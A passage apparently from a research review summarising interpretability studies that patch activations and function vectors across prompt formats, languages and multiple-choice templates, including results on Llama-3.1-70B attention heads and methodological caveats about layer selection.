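*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests something closer to a formatting change. It takes function vectors, which summarize a task the model has learned from solved examples, from runs with one template and patches them into runs with another. The average recovery was between 0.10 and 0.30, with large differences between tasks. This average understates what the best layer achieves because it includes layers where a patch had little chance of working, but picking the best layer for each task after seeing the results would overstate it.

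*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) patched activations between open-ended English, open-ended French, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, largely the same heads drove the answer for every combination of formats, though what they encoded depended on the format. Another group of heads represented the concept in much the same way in all formats but did not appear to drive the answer. A researcher who chose heads only by how stable their representations were could therefore pick the wrong ones.

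Yang and colleagues' results on standard benchmarks imply what share of the accuracy gap between option symbols an internal change can recover. However, they amplified the outputs of selected attention heads rather than copying activations from the better format.
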